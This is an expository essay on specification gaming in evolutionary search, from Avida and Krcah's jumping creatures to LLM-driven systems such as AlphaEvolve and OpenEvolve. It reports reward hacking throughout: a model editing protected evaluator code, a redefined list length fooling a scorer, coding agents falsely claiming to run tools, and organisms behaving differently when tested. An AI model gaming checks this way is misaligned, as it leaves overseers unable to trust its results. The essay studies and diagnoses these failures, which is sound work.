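In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complex operation could evolve. The operation, EQU, compares two 32-bit numbers and reports which bits match. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's processor time by 32. Eight simpler operations multiplied it by factors from 2 to 16, with larger factors for harder operations. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of another 50 where only EQU was rewarded. Like partial credit in Hinton and Nowlan's network,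 the smaller bonuses let selection favor intermediate stages.

Lehman and colleagues report that each population evolved a different solution, using between 17 and 43 instructions, and that several lineages passed through harmful mutations on the way. Two of those mutations halved the organism's fitness, but each set up a later mutation that completed EQU. Discarding every organism less fit than its parent would have ended those lineages.

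Avida is a mixed case because no program ranks the organisms and chooses parents, but the designer still writes a rule for what earns rewards, which makes gaming possible again. When Ofria added a test to remove mutants that copied themselves faster, organisms evolved that passed the test and copied themselves faster anyway. Other surprises in Avida didn't defeat the researchers' purposes. Reviewers of one paper pointed out that some of its data fell into two clusters. The researchers then found that one group of populations had genomes about as long as the founder's 50 instructions and the other had genomes about twice as long. A mutation had put a second copying instruction into the loop that copies the genome, so in genomes with an odd number of instructions the loop failed to stop at the end and copied everything again.

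A product can also persist without being rewarded if losing it would damage something else the organism needs. Researchers using Aevol, a simulation with a more realistic genome, evolved organisms that secreted a molecule useful to all their neighbours. They then made secretion reduce the producer's fitness more. Most populations soon stopped secreting, but some continued, even when the researchers repeated this second stage many times from the same starting population. In those populations, the gene for secretion often overlapped with a gene needed for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion usually also damaged metabolism. In principle a designer could build in such an overlap, but would need to know which genes are essential to the organism.

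### When the score is survival

Core War has recently become a third kind of case. Ray thought that its programs could copy themselves but would probably never evolve, because random changes break them. A language model can propose more sensible changes. In *Digital Red Queen* (January 2026), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues had a model write and revise Core War programs. In each round, they searched for a program that survived well against the winners of all earlier rounds, then added it to the opponents. Over the rounds, the winners also got better at fighting human-written programs that had played no part in the selection.

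Fitness here is set externally, but the score measures survival in battle, and players are meant to crash their opponents by any means. The criterion closely matches the goal, as long as the goal is a program that wins at Core War.

Lehman and colleagues describe a contest where the same tactic was a fault. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entrant, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move absurdly far away. Its opponents expanded their model of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The network won by outlasting its opponents, but the organiser presumably wanted good tic-tac-toe. Scoring by survival removes the gap between score and goal only when the designer wants survival.

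### Survival inside a genetic algorithm

The converse also holds. Even when a designer scores every candidate, what persists depends partly on how well it survives being copied.

The classic example is bloat. In genetic programming, where the candidates are programs, researchers found that their programs kept growing until the search became very slow. Most of the new code could be deleted without changing what the programs did.

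Suppose two programs get the same fitness score, but one has 20 working instructions and the other has the same 20 plus 80 inert ones. Reproduction changes one instruction at random, and nine out of ten changes to working code ruin the program, so 10% of the first program's children work. For the second program, 80% of changes hit inert code and a tenth of the rest are harmless, so 82% of its children work. The second program therefore leaves about eight times as many working children as the first, despite having the same score.

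In the Price equation, this advantage comes from the second term, which covers changes during copying. It also depends on how the designer set up the copying. If each instruction had its own fixed chance of changing, the 20 working instructions would mutate just as often with or without inert neighbours, so the extra code would not protect them. In Aevol, long stretches of inert code are a disadvantage because mutations include duplications and deletions of large pieces of the genome. Carole Knibbe and her colleagues found that selection for robustness against these mutations keeps genomes short when mutation rates are high.

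Bloated programs take longer to test, and they seldom improve when nearly all their mutations land in inert code. Neither problem is gaming as defined here, because a bloated program performs as well as its score indicates. The criterion does not measure testing time or the potential for further improvement. Penalising length directly addresses the slower testing, but the designer then has to decide how many points to deduct per instruction.

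Researchers expected that letting a search adjust its own mutation rate would improve results, because it could settle on a rate that suited the problem. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution instead switched mutation off. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that mutates less does better over the next few generations. It also stops adapting, but it may displace the lineages that can still change before this puts it at a disadvantage.

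A less drastic version occurred in an experiment in Avida. Jeff Clune and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, first measured which mutation rate gave the fastest adaptation and then let the rate evolve. It settled far below that optimum under a wide range of settings. When they built a simple problem in which no improvement required a temporary setback, the rate evolved to near the optimum. When they added setbacks to the problem, the rate fell short again. Problems with setbacks, such as evolving EQU, are also the ones where designers most need mutation to continue.

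### Searching for novelty

Some researchers have responded to unreliable objectives by dropping the objective. One of them, Kenneth Stanley, got the idea from Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing which ones to breed. He was breeding from a picture that looked like an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now resembled wheels. A few generations later he had a picture of a car. He would have been unlikely to start by selecting alien faces if he had been trying to evolve a car.

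Stanley and Joel Lehman turned this into an algorithm called novelty search, which they tested in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). It works like a genetic algorithm except that a candidate's score is how different its behaviour is from what the search has already seen:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $x$ is the candidate's behaviour, and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier novelties. Candidates that are different enough join the archive, so a novel behaviour soon stops earning a high score.

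Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, defining a robot's behaviour as the place where it ended up. They also ran the search with a conventional criterion, which rewarded robots for finishing a short straight-line distance from the exit. In a maze of medium difficulty both methods worked, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the conventional search about 56,000. In a harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the conventional search in three.

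The harder maze has dead ends near the exit. A robot in one of them scores well under the fitness criterion but can't improve without first moving away, which lowers its score. Novelty search gives high scores to the first robots that reach the dead end and lower scores to later arrivals, because they are no longer new. Robots that go somewhere else now score higher, and one of those routes eventually leads out.

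The robot in the dead end really is close to the exit, and the highest possible score belongs to a robot that reaches the exit, as the designers wanted. This should therefore not count as gaming. The problem is that selecting for closeness to the exit leads the search into the dead end. With Karl Sims's falling towers, the top score itself went to something useless, so a search that found the highest-scoring candidate would have made matters worse. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the designer would accept the highest-scoring candidate that could exist. If so, a different search method may help; otherwise, the designer needs a different criterion.

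Novelty search also needs a criterion. Lehman and Stanley chose final position as the behaviour to compare, and checked separately whether the robot had reached the exit to determine success. The choice of behaviour matters a great deal. When they opened a gap in the outer wall, robots could keep earning novelty by driving ever farther outside the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only a handful of 100 runs, about as rarely as the conventional search did.

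### Minimal criteria

To address endless wandering, Lehman and Stanley (2010) added a condition that every candidate has to meet. A candidate that fails gets a novelty score of zero and doesn't reproduce. This minimal criterion resembles natural selection in one respect, since an organism has to live long enough to reproduce but isn't rewarded for exceeding that standard in any particular way.

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017), Jonathan Brant and Stanley dropped the novelty score as well. They evolved mazes and maze-running robots together. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. The algorithm did not rank the candidates that qualified. Over a run, the mazes still became more complex, and robots evolved that could solve them.

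When selection uses a threshold, an exploit gains no advantage from scoring far above it. In the earlier population of 90 honest candidates (score 10) and 10 exploits (score 30), proportional selection raised the exploits' share from 10% to 25% in one generation. If every candidate with a score of at least 8 gets the same number of copies, that share stays at 10% on average, because both kinds pass.

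This protection is limited. If the designer sets the threshold at 20, only the exploits qualify, and they take over at once. Even with a low threshold, exploits can accumulate if they are easier to reach by mutation than the intended solutions, or if they survive copying better, as bloated programs do. A low threshold also lets candidates qualify by the easiest route. In Brant and Stanley's system, many robots could qualify by solving the same simple maze. They later limited how many robots each maze could qualify, which made easy mazes a scarce resource. A designer who wants one excellent robot still needs some measure of excellence to pick it out of the resulting variety.

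### Gaming a measure of diversity

A measure of novelty or diversity is also a proxy, and selection can game it. The robots that drove out through the gap in the wall were new every time, but only in a way nobody cared about. The risk grows when a language model judges novelty or diversity.

ACES, a system that Julien Pourcel and colleagues described in 2024, uses language models to produce a varied collection of programming puzzles. The models write new puzzles and, in a separate step, label each one with the skills needed to solve it. The archive has a compartment for each combination of skills, and the goal is to fill as many compartments as possible with difficult puzzles. Dharna and colleagues cite ACES as a case of language models manipulating a labelling system to maximise their apparent performance.

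Mislabelling is rewarded because it makes the collection look more diverse by the system's count. If a puzzle needs only string handling but is also labelled as needing graph search and recursion, it opens a compartment that an accurate label would have left empty. More mislabelled puzzles can then fill the collection in the same way. Counting compartments will not reveal the problem, so someone has to solve the puzzles and check which skills they required.

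*OMNI* (2023), by Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, nonetheless argues for giving language models more of this work. It concerns a learning program that should keep finding new tasks worth mastering. Researchers have tried to define "worth mastering" by formula, for instance by learning progress, which favours the tasks the learner is currently improving at fastest. But a learner driven by this formula can spend its time on endless learnable tasks that nobody would find interesting, such as slight variations on old ones. Zhang and colleagues expect any such formula to fail under optimisation, as Goodhart's law suggests. They propose asking a language model which tasks are interesting, because it has learned from human writing what people find interesting. In their experiments, learners guided this way mastered more tasks than learners that chose tasks at random or by learning progress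 alone.

The argument against hand-written formulas is convincing, but a model's opinion is also a measurable proxy for what people find interesting. In the main experiments, the model chose from a list of tasks that the researchers had prepared, so the tasks were not under selection to please it. The result is good evidence that a language model can sort a list sensibly, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if tasks evolved for many generations with the model's approval as their fitness.

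Earlier work on evolved images shows both outcomes. The Innovation Engine, which Lehman and colleagues describe, evolves pictures towards many targets at once and scores them with a neural network. Its makers entered some of the pictures in a juried art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%. The jurors, who had played no part in the evolutionary selection, accepted the pictures and gave them an award. But in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune evolved images to raise a network's confidence that they showed a particular object. Many of the winning images were patterns or static that no person could recognise, although the network's confidence in them was above 99%.

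## Evolutionary search driven by language models

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a language model performs mutation by reading programs that have scored well and writing edited versions of them. The system otherwise works like any genetic algorithm. The fitness criterion is still a proxy, but the candidates come from a model that can read the task and was trained on a great deal of human code.

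### One pass through the loop

According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program and an evaluation function. The system then repeats four steps.

1. It picks some of the better programs from an archive of earlier ones.
2. It gives their code and the problem description to a language model, which proposes an edit.
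3. The evaluator runs the edited program within a time limit and returns one or more scores.
4. The program goes into the archive with its scores, and later prompts can draw on it.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) gives an example involving circles, in which the evolving program proposes the centres. The evaluator rejects malformed output, computes the radius itself and returns it as the score. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, so a candidate can't rewrite the scoring rule, but it can still submit output that the evaluator's author didn't anticipate.

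For hard problems, AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for a good answer instead of programs that state one. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then start a fast search through millions of objects. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

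Other developers have released open-source systems with the same loop, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit software. A parent agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive of agents and the rule for choosing parents outside the code that the agents could change.

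### When variation is no longer blind

Selection can only spread an exploit that some candidate already has, and a language model can write exploits that random mutation would practically never produce. Suppose an exploit requires one particular line of 40 characters, and a partial line doesn't raise fitness. Typing at random from a set of 100 characters produces that line once in $10^{80}$ tries on average. If a language model writes an equivalent line in one edit out of 1,000, a run of 2,500 edits has a 92% chance of producing at least one.

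One mathematician interviewed by Bäuerle and colleagues reported such an exploit, in which AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". In Python, a programmer can define a new type of list and choose what number it returns when other code checks its length. An evaluator that counts items by checking the length will then accept whatever number the candidate's author chose. This is an ordinary, well-documented feature of the language, so a model trained on code can write such a class in one step.

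Unlike a random mutation operator, a language model can also use information about the test. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to make coding agents less likely to claim they had run a tool when they hadn't. Some agents scored highly without solving the problem, more often when the functions that checked for false claims were not hidden.

Dharna and colleagues argue that language models "supercharge" the old failures instead of curing them. In one of their cases, from reinforcement learning, researchers had a language model judge what looks like progress in the dungeon game NetHack, and used its judgements to reward a program learning to reach a character called the Oracle. The program succeeded in 40% of its attempts, which was unprecedented. It did so by eating a yellow mould on the first level, which made it hallucinate, and waiting until a nearby monster looked like the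 Oracle. Earlier methods had not found this loophole. The researchers speculated that the new rewards led the program to explore more deeply and meet rarer features of the game. This was not a controlled comparison, but it fits the arithmetic above, since the first strong search can expose a flaw in a test that weak searches missed for years.

A language model makes legitimate solutions easier to find as well as exploits. It can also follow a written rule, such as a line in the problem description saying that a schedule must include every job, which random mutation cannot do. Dharna and colleagues' cases show that language models produce elaborate exploits, but not that they produce them more often than random mutation would on the same task.

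The candidate programs still have no motives, but it is harder to say whether the model that wrote them had something like one. The model might leave out a check by mistake or because it inferred that doing so would raise the score, and the resulting program could be identical. Selection has the same effect in both cases, so "gaming" can keep its meaning here.

### Eleven mathematicians

Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians at universities in the United States and Europe access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians chose their own research problems and ran more than 2,300 experiments. Two researchers analysed interviews, messages from a shared discussion channel and logs.

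They call reward hacking a frequent failure pattern. Besides the redefined list, they describe candidates that returned an unexpected type of data, which the evaluation function scored highly. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians looked for such faults in the shape of the score curve and in pictures of the objects the programs had constructed. They seldom found faults by reading code, since a winning program could exceed 1,000 lines.

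Part of their work was devising partial credit. One problem asked for a small number of hyperplanes (flat surfaces in a space of many dimensions) that together cut through every edge of a shape. Scoring only the number of hyperplanes gave no credit to a set that missed a few edges, so the search could not improve such sets gradually. The participant suggested counting the edges that were cut, but warned that in this kind of problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could build on incomplete sets without scoring them above complete ones. The right penalty depends on the problem. If each extra hyperplane lowers the score by one point and each missed edge lowers it by a tenth of a point, dropping a hyperplane raises a set's score even if nine more edges are missed.

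The builders also supplied a critique agent, a language model that inspected each experiment before it started, using a prompt that listed the kinds of loophole they had met during development. Users could also run the evaluator on a small scale at this stage. Bäuerle and colleagues say that the agent was effective at spotting common reward hacks, but that new ones still commonly emerged during the runs. A list of known loopholes would help least against these new hacks. They later concede that they have limited evidence that their aids were effective. They had the configurations of all 2,300 experiments but do not report how many were hacked, or whether the experiments that the agent checked did better than the others.

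### Lucky scores and missing replies

Another team at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design probes meant to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the search started from an existing design and tried about 2,500 new ones, scoring each by its errors on a validation set.

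The errors dropped sharply early in the run, but the team believes much of the drop was luck. Probe training starts from random numbers, so the same design does better on some attempts than on others, and a search that keeps the best results keeps the lucky ones, an effect called regressional Goodhart. If real quality and luck vary equally across designs, averaging four attempts per design cuts the variance of the luck to a quarter, which raises the real share of a design's apparent advantage from a half to $1/(1 + 1/4)$, or 80%. Kramár and colleagues used this kind of fix, running several random seeds for each design.

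The search produced a better probe. On test data not used in the search, the weighted error fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the final one. This improvement was smaller than the one on the validation data, and the final design was about as good as the best ones the team had made by hand.

A second search on the same project, for prompts that would test the defences, had a plainer fault. Its evaluator counted a missing reply as a success, and some of the prompts the search selected were so long that they crashed the server. The team changed the rule to count a missing reply as a failure. The tic-tac-toe network that crashed its opponents in 1997 had benefited from a similar rule, and Kramár and colleagues liken their case to one in the mathematical work of Georgiev and colleagues.

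Kramár and colleagues found that surprises like this were common. They recommend starting with a short run, tracking measures that the search does not optimise, and finding out why those measures lag behind the score before starting a longer run. The mathematicians, who also used AlphaEvolve but with quite different aims, arrived at nearly the same routine, stopping and restarting short experiments before committing to long ones.

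### Programs that kept everything

The best-documented exploit in this group comes from an attempt to save memory. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to find rules for discarding most of this cache while losing as little accuracy as possible. Each candidate ranked the tokens and returned a list of those to keep. The evaluator deleted the rest and tested the model with questions about long texts.

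Two of four runs produced rules that scored 95.6 in a full test while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with the whole cache. Poudel and colleagues thought the scores were suspiciously close, and when they inspected individual tokens, they found that both rules had kept all of them.

The fault was a missing slice at the end of one line of code. Suppose a rule must keep two tokens out of five. A standard function reorders the five positions so that the two best come last, and the slice then takes the last two. Without the slice, the rule returns all five. The evaluator didn't check the list's length against the number of tokens allowed, so a rule that discarded nothing looked like one that always discarded the right tokens.

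After Poudel and colleagues restored the slice, one rule scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. They had scored the same before because neither discarded anything, so their rankings of the tokens had no effect, and selection had stopped distinguishing a mediocre ranking from a terrible one. The best rule in the project scored 84.6.

This exploit took only one deletion, so a blind mutation of the kind GenProg relied on could have found it without any knowledge of programming tricks. The language model was also poor at finding the real improvement, which required it to pick up measurements that the starting program had ignored. The programs in these four runs had access to the three signals behind the project's best rule, but in 2,000 rounds none used any of them. Poudel and colleagues used a fairly small language model and suggest that a stronger one might search more widely.

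The search failed again after they rewrote the starting program. Comments in the file now marked the part the model was free to change, and the code that selected tokens lay outside it. By round 1,073 of a longer run, the best program used the same three signals as the project's best rule and scored about 90.7, close to that rule's 91.2 at the same level of compression. In round 1,264 another program scored 95.6, but the model had edited the protected code and removed the slice again. The search kept this program as its new best and dropped the legitimate one.

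OpenEvolve's default instructions did not state that part of the file was closed, and the software that applied the model's edits did not reject changes to that part, so the model broke no stated or enforced limit. Poudel and colleagues now treat a list of the wrong length as invalid output, which gets no score. They report the program from round 1,073 as the result of the run because the later score measured only the fault.

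Both exploits were easy to notice because they reached a known ceiling. A rule that kept 20% of the cache when allowed 12% would probably have gained a few points and been mistaken for a good idea.

### When the evaluator is itself a model

Rainbow Teaming, a system that Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues described in 2024, evolves prompts that bring out unsafe replies from a language model, so that developers can find the model's weaknesses. A neural network classifier estimated the probability that each reply was unsafe, and the first version of the system used that probability as the prompt's fitness.

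Some of the winning prompts worked as intended. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that others had caused the classifier to label safe replies as unsafe. The prompts had drifted so far from ordinary text that neither the target model nor the classifier handled them properly. The search rewarded the classifier's errors as much as the target's failures, although only the target's failures were useful, and ineffective prompts filled the archive.

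This is extremal Goodhart, which also occurred when evolved images fooled an image classifier. In ACES, false descriptions of puzzles similarly misled the labelling model. Samvelyan's team replaced the score with a judge that compares replies with one another. He says the judge resisted this kind of hacking better, but he gives no figures. With this judge, raising a probability from 0.98 to 0.99 no longer gives a prompt an advantage, but the judge is still a model that a search could learn to exploit.

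### An audit of five scorers

All these reports describe faults that somebody happened to notice. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, published in October 2026 by Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research, comes closer to counting such faults. The team mainly wanted to learn whether evolutionary search is worth its cost. They compared three search methods with the simple alternative of asking a language model for thousands of independent programs and keeping the best. To make the comparison fair, they also checked whether the winning programs worked as intended.

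They used five tasks. Three concern computer systems:

- **Transaction scheduling** asks for an order in which to process 300 database transactions, and rewards throughput.
- **Cloudcast** asks for a cheap way to send data to several places over a network.
- **PRISM** asks for a schedule for servers that run language models, and rewards the rate of useful responses.

The other two tasks are geometry problems. In circle packing, a program fits circles into a square. In the Heilbronn problem, it places points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Each method ran 40 times on each task, with 200 rounds per run, for a total of 600 runs. All runs used gpt-5-mini as the language model.

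The last column of the table gives the best evolved score divided by the best score from independent sampling, before and after the team removed the exploits.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | 5.06 fell to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 | Under 0.1% |
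| Cloudcast | A working plan with a false price | 2 of 113 | 1.08 fell to 1.05 |
| PRISM | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because a filter had removed them |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

Three of the five scorers therefore accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The largest claimed advantage in the study, a score five times that of independent sampling, came from a schedule that left out 297 of its 300 transactions. Without this trick, the advantage was 2%. The search had found the trick early, and further computing did not improve on it.

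The smaller drop, from 1.08 to 1.05, had a different cause. These Cloudcast plans did deliver their data, but the simulator calculated the cost from the program's description of the network instead of the real network, so a program could lower its cost by submitting false prices. Running the program again reproduced the false cost, so the team could catch the fault only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

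Selection spread the exploits within a run, as takeover calculations predict. In the worst run on transaction scheduling, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the same score as those programs.

In the table as a whole, the best program was an exploit in 29 of 593 runs, about 5%. Engineers usually repeat the search and keep only the best result, which makes them more likely to end up with an exploit. If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit, as on transaction scheduling, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 40 runs does, and if that exploit outscores everything else, it is the result they keep. The study has 15 of these best results, one for each of its three methods on each of its five tasks. Without the checks, at least six would have been exploits: all three on PRISM, two on transaction scheduling and one on Cloudcast.

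How often a flawed scorer leads to an exploit also depends on the model that writes the candidates. When the team repeated the three systems tasks with gemini-2.5-flash, all 118 of the winning schedules they checked included every transaction, although the scorer was no stricter. Three Cloudcast winners still misreported their prices. The difference on scheduling, 0 of 118 winners omitting transactions against 3 of 120, is small enough to be chance, so it is no basis for ranking the two models. But it does mean that exploit-free runs with one model are only weak evidence that the scorer is sound.

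### Why two tasks resisted

The two geometry tasks held up because their evaluators checked the answers completely. A program for the Heilbronn problem returns a list of points. The evaluator rejects the list unless every required point is present and inside the triangle, and it can then calculate the area of every triangle the points form. Ten points form only 120 triangles, so the check is quick. The program cannot leave out part of the answer or supply any of the numbers used to judge it.

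The Cloudcast simulator, by contrast, took some of its data from the candidate without checking it, and the scheduling evaluator never counted the transactions. Both faults can also occur outside computer systems. Counting 300 transactions is easier than measuring 120 triangles, and the designers could have included that check from the start. But a complete answer in geometry has a short, standard definition, while a working scheduler has to satisfy many conditions that engineers take for granted.

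Mathematics does not always allow a complete check. Suppose a problem requires a curve that never drops below zero, and the evaluator checks 1,000 points along it. A program can score higher by letting the curve dip below zero between those points. Checking more points narrows the gaps but never closes them, so the designer needs an argument that covers the whole curve. Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of verifier strongly affects the quality of AlphaEvolve's results.

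### Who reports the exploits

Most of these accounts come from people who built the system or designed the search. Their reports that failures happened are credible, since nobody gains by inventing a fault in their own work. But the builders also decide which failures to look for and which to publish, and only Oved and colleagues among them report how often failures occurred.

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. The company had published the code, which allowed users to test some of it and find that it was slower than claimed. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which had let some programs avoid the check for correct answers.

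The audit by Oved and colleagues is the strongest evidence here because they had no stake in the three search methods they tested. However, it covers only five tasks and mostly one language model, and it counts only the exploits the team knew how to look for. Seven winning Cloudcast programs would not run again, so the team could not check them.

### Results that hold up

These searches have produced real discoveries despite exploits. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits FunSearch with finding cap sets, a kind of combinatorial object, large enough to beat the best known bounds, and AlphaEvolve with finding better methods for multiplying complex matrices. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most, improved on it on several and fell short on others. The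 mathematicians in the interview study have published several papers on their findings.

Results that anyone can check can be trusted even if the search that produced them was full of exploits. For example, someone who claims a better arrangement of points can publish the coordinates, and readers can verify them without knowing how the program found them. A loophole in the evaluator still wastes computing time, but the first reader who repeats the measurement will probably catch a false result.

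Scoring a program on a finite set of cases can't establish that it works for infinitely many. For a problem about Kakeya sets in finite fields, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write a program meant to work for every size of the problem, and scored it on a range of sizes. A program could score well and still fail on every size outside that range. They gave the program to a second AI system, Deep Think, which derived a proof that the construction always works. The proof served as a held-out test covering all the remaining sizes. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

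Bérczi describes the same division of labour. AlphaEvolve proposes constructions that a computer can check, while the mathematician has to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics and prove whatever goes beyond the tested cases. Such proofs are possible in few other fields. The designer of a cache rule or a network planner can test the program on other data and with stricter checks, but cannot prove that it will do what its users want.

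## What happens when designers repair the test

A designer who finds an exploit usually changes the criterion or the test and runs the search again. Selection then acts on the repaired version, which may have its own flaws. Charles Ofria tried three versions of one test in Avida, the world where self-copying programs get extra processor time for doing logical operations on numbers. Lehman and colleagues describe all three, and the first two failed for different reasons.

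### Three tests in Avida

Ofria was studying how organisms in Avida cope with high mutation rates. A lineage can spread by copying itself faster, which it does by performing rewarded tasks. It can also spread by becoming more robust, so that mutations ruin fewer of its offspring. To isolate the effect of robustness, Ofria tried to block every mutation that made an organism copy itself faster.

Dharna and colleagues attribute this work to a 2001 paper, *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, whose findings show why the two effects need separating. The paper compared 40 pairs of populations, with one population in each pair mutating four times as fast as the other. It confirmed that selection favours the group of related genotypes with the highest average copying rate, so the fastest single genotype can lose if most of its mutants are slow.

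Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's program paused the population and ran the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the program deleted it. This should have kept copying rates in the population from rising. They stayed level at first but later began to climb.

The test environment supplied the same input numbers every time, while the main population received random ones. Some organisms evolved to behave differently when they received the test's numbers. According to Lehman and colleagues, they stopped copying themselves. In an earlier account in Discover (2005), they stopped processing numbers, which would have lost them their extra processor time. Either response let them pass, because the test removed only mutants that were faster than their parents.

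This could evolve without any organism representing the test. Suppose a mutation makes a program stall when it reads one particular pair of numbers. That pair almost never appears in the main population, so the mutation does little harm there and can persist by chance. A later mutation that speeds up copying would normally get the organism deleted, but a mutant in this lineage stalls in the test and survives. The need for two mutations may explain why the rates stayed level for a while.

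Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the main population, so organisms could no longer recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it in the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards.

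This worked because faster copying could make up for deaths in the test. Suppose a task doubles an organism's copying rate and the organism performs it with probability $q$. It passes the test with probability $1-q$, and its lineage then copies itself $1+q$ times as fast on average. With $q = 0.5$, half of these mutants die in the test, but the survivors' lineages grow 1.5 times as fast in every later generation. After two generations without another mutation, the expected number of descendants is $0.5 \times 1.5^2 = 1.125$ times what it would have been without the task.

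The program tested only new mutants, so a lineage risked deletion once per mutation but gained in every generation. If the program had tested every newborn, the lineage's numbers would have been multiplied each generation by $(1-q)(1+q) = 1-q^2$, which is always below one, and the trick would have died out. This result depends on the size of the reward. If the task tripled the copying rate and the organism did it a quarter of the time, the multiplier would be $0.75 \times 1.5 = 1.125$, and the trick would spread even if every newborn were tested.

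Ofria's last version dropped the separate test environment. His program tracked copying rates along each lineage in the live population and removed any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. Under the earlier tests, an organism could copy slowly in the test environment and still copy quickly in the population, where speed was an advantage. The last version measured speed in the population itself, so a lineage couldn't benefit from faster copying without the program detecting it. Tracking a whole lineage also removes most of the effect of chance, because an organism that performs a task half the time will have some descendants that perform it.

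Lehman and colleagues call this fix successful but don't say how many populations Ofria ran with it or for how long. In 2005 he was still telling *Discover* that he couldn't get the organisms to stop adapting.

### Repairs that left the advantage in place

Peter Krcah, who built on Karl Sims's work with virtual creatures, tried to breed creatures that jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most results jumped as he intended; they were about 15 cm tall and rose about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally, a run produced a rigid tower that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

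Krcah changed the criterion to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower scores nothing on this measure. The new runs produced some extremely tall creatures that seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air as it turned over.

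Height was as valuable under the new criterion as under the old one. A 70 cm pole that turns upside down lifts its foot by roughly 70 cm, ten times the height of an honest jump, and a longer pole scores more. The repair stopped creatures from scoring by standing tall, but let them score by being tall and falling over. A criterion closer to the meaning of "jump" would measure the gap between the ground and the lowest part of the body at each moment, whichever part that is, and take the largest gap. Being tall doesn't help a standing tower on that measure, and it helps a falling pole much less, because the head comes down as the foot goes up. (Lehman and colleagues don't report whether Krcah tried it.)

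In another project, William Punch and a group of physicists used a genetic algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The fitness function was the physicists' own model of the forces between carbon atoms, which they had checked thoroughly. The search returned very low-energy arrangements in which every atom occupied the same point. The physicists asked why the genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model didn't cover that case. The physicists patched the model to keep atoms apart. The next search found very low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

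The physicists had presumably checked their model on arrangements that resemble real carbon. A search that minimises energy isn't confined to those arrangements, and it will move to others whose energy the model underestimates. Each patch corrects one error without showing how many remain. The physicists could instead have confined the search to distances and angles that occur in known carbon structures, where they had reason to trust the model. But this would also have excluded some of the new structures they were looking for.

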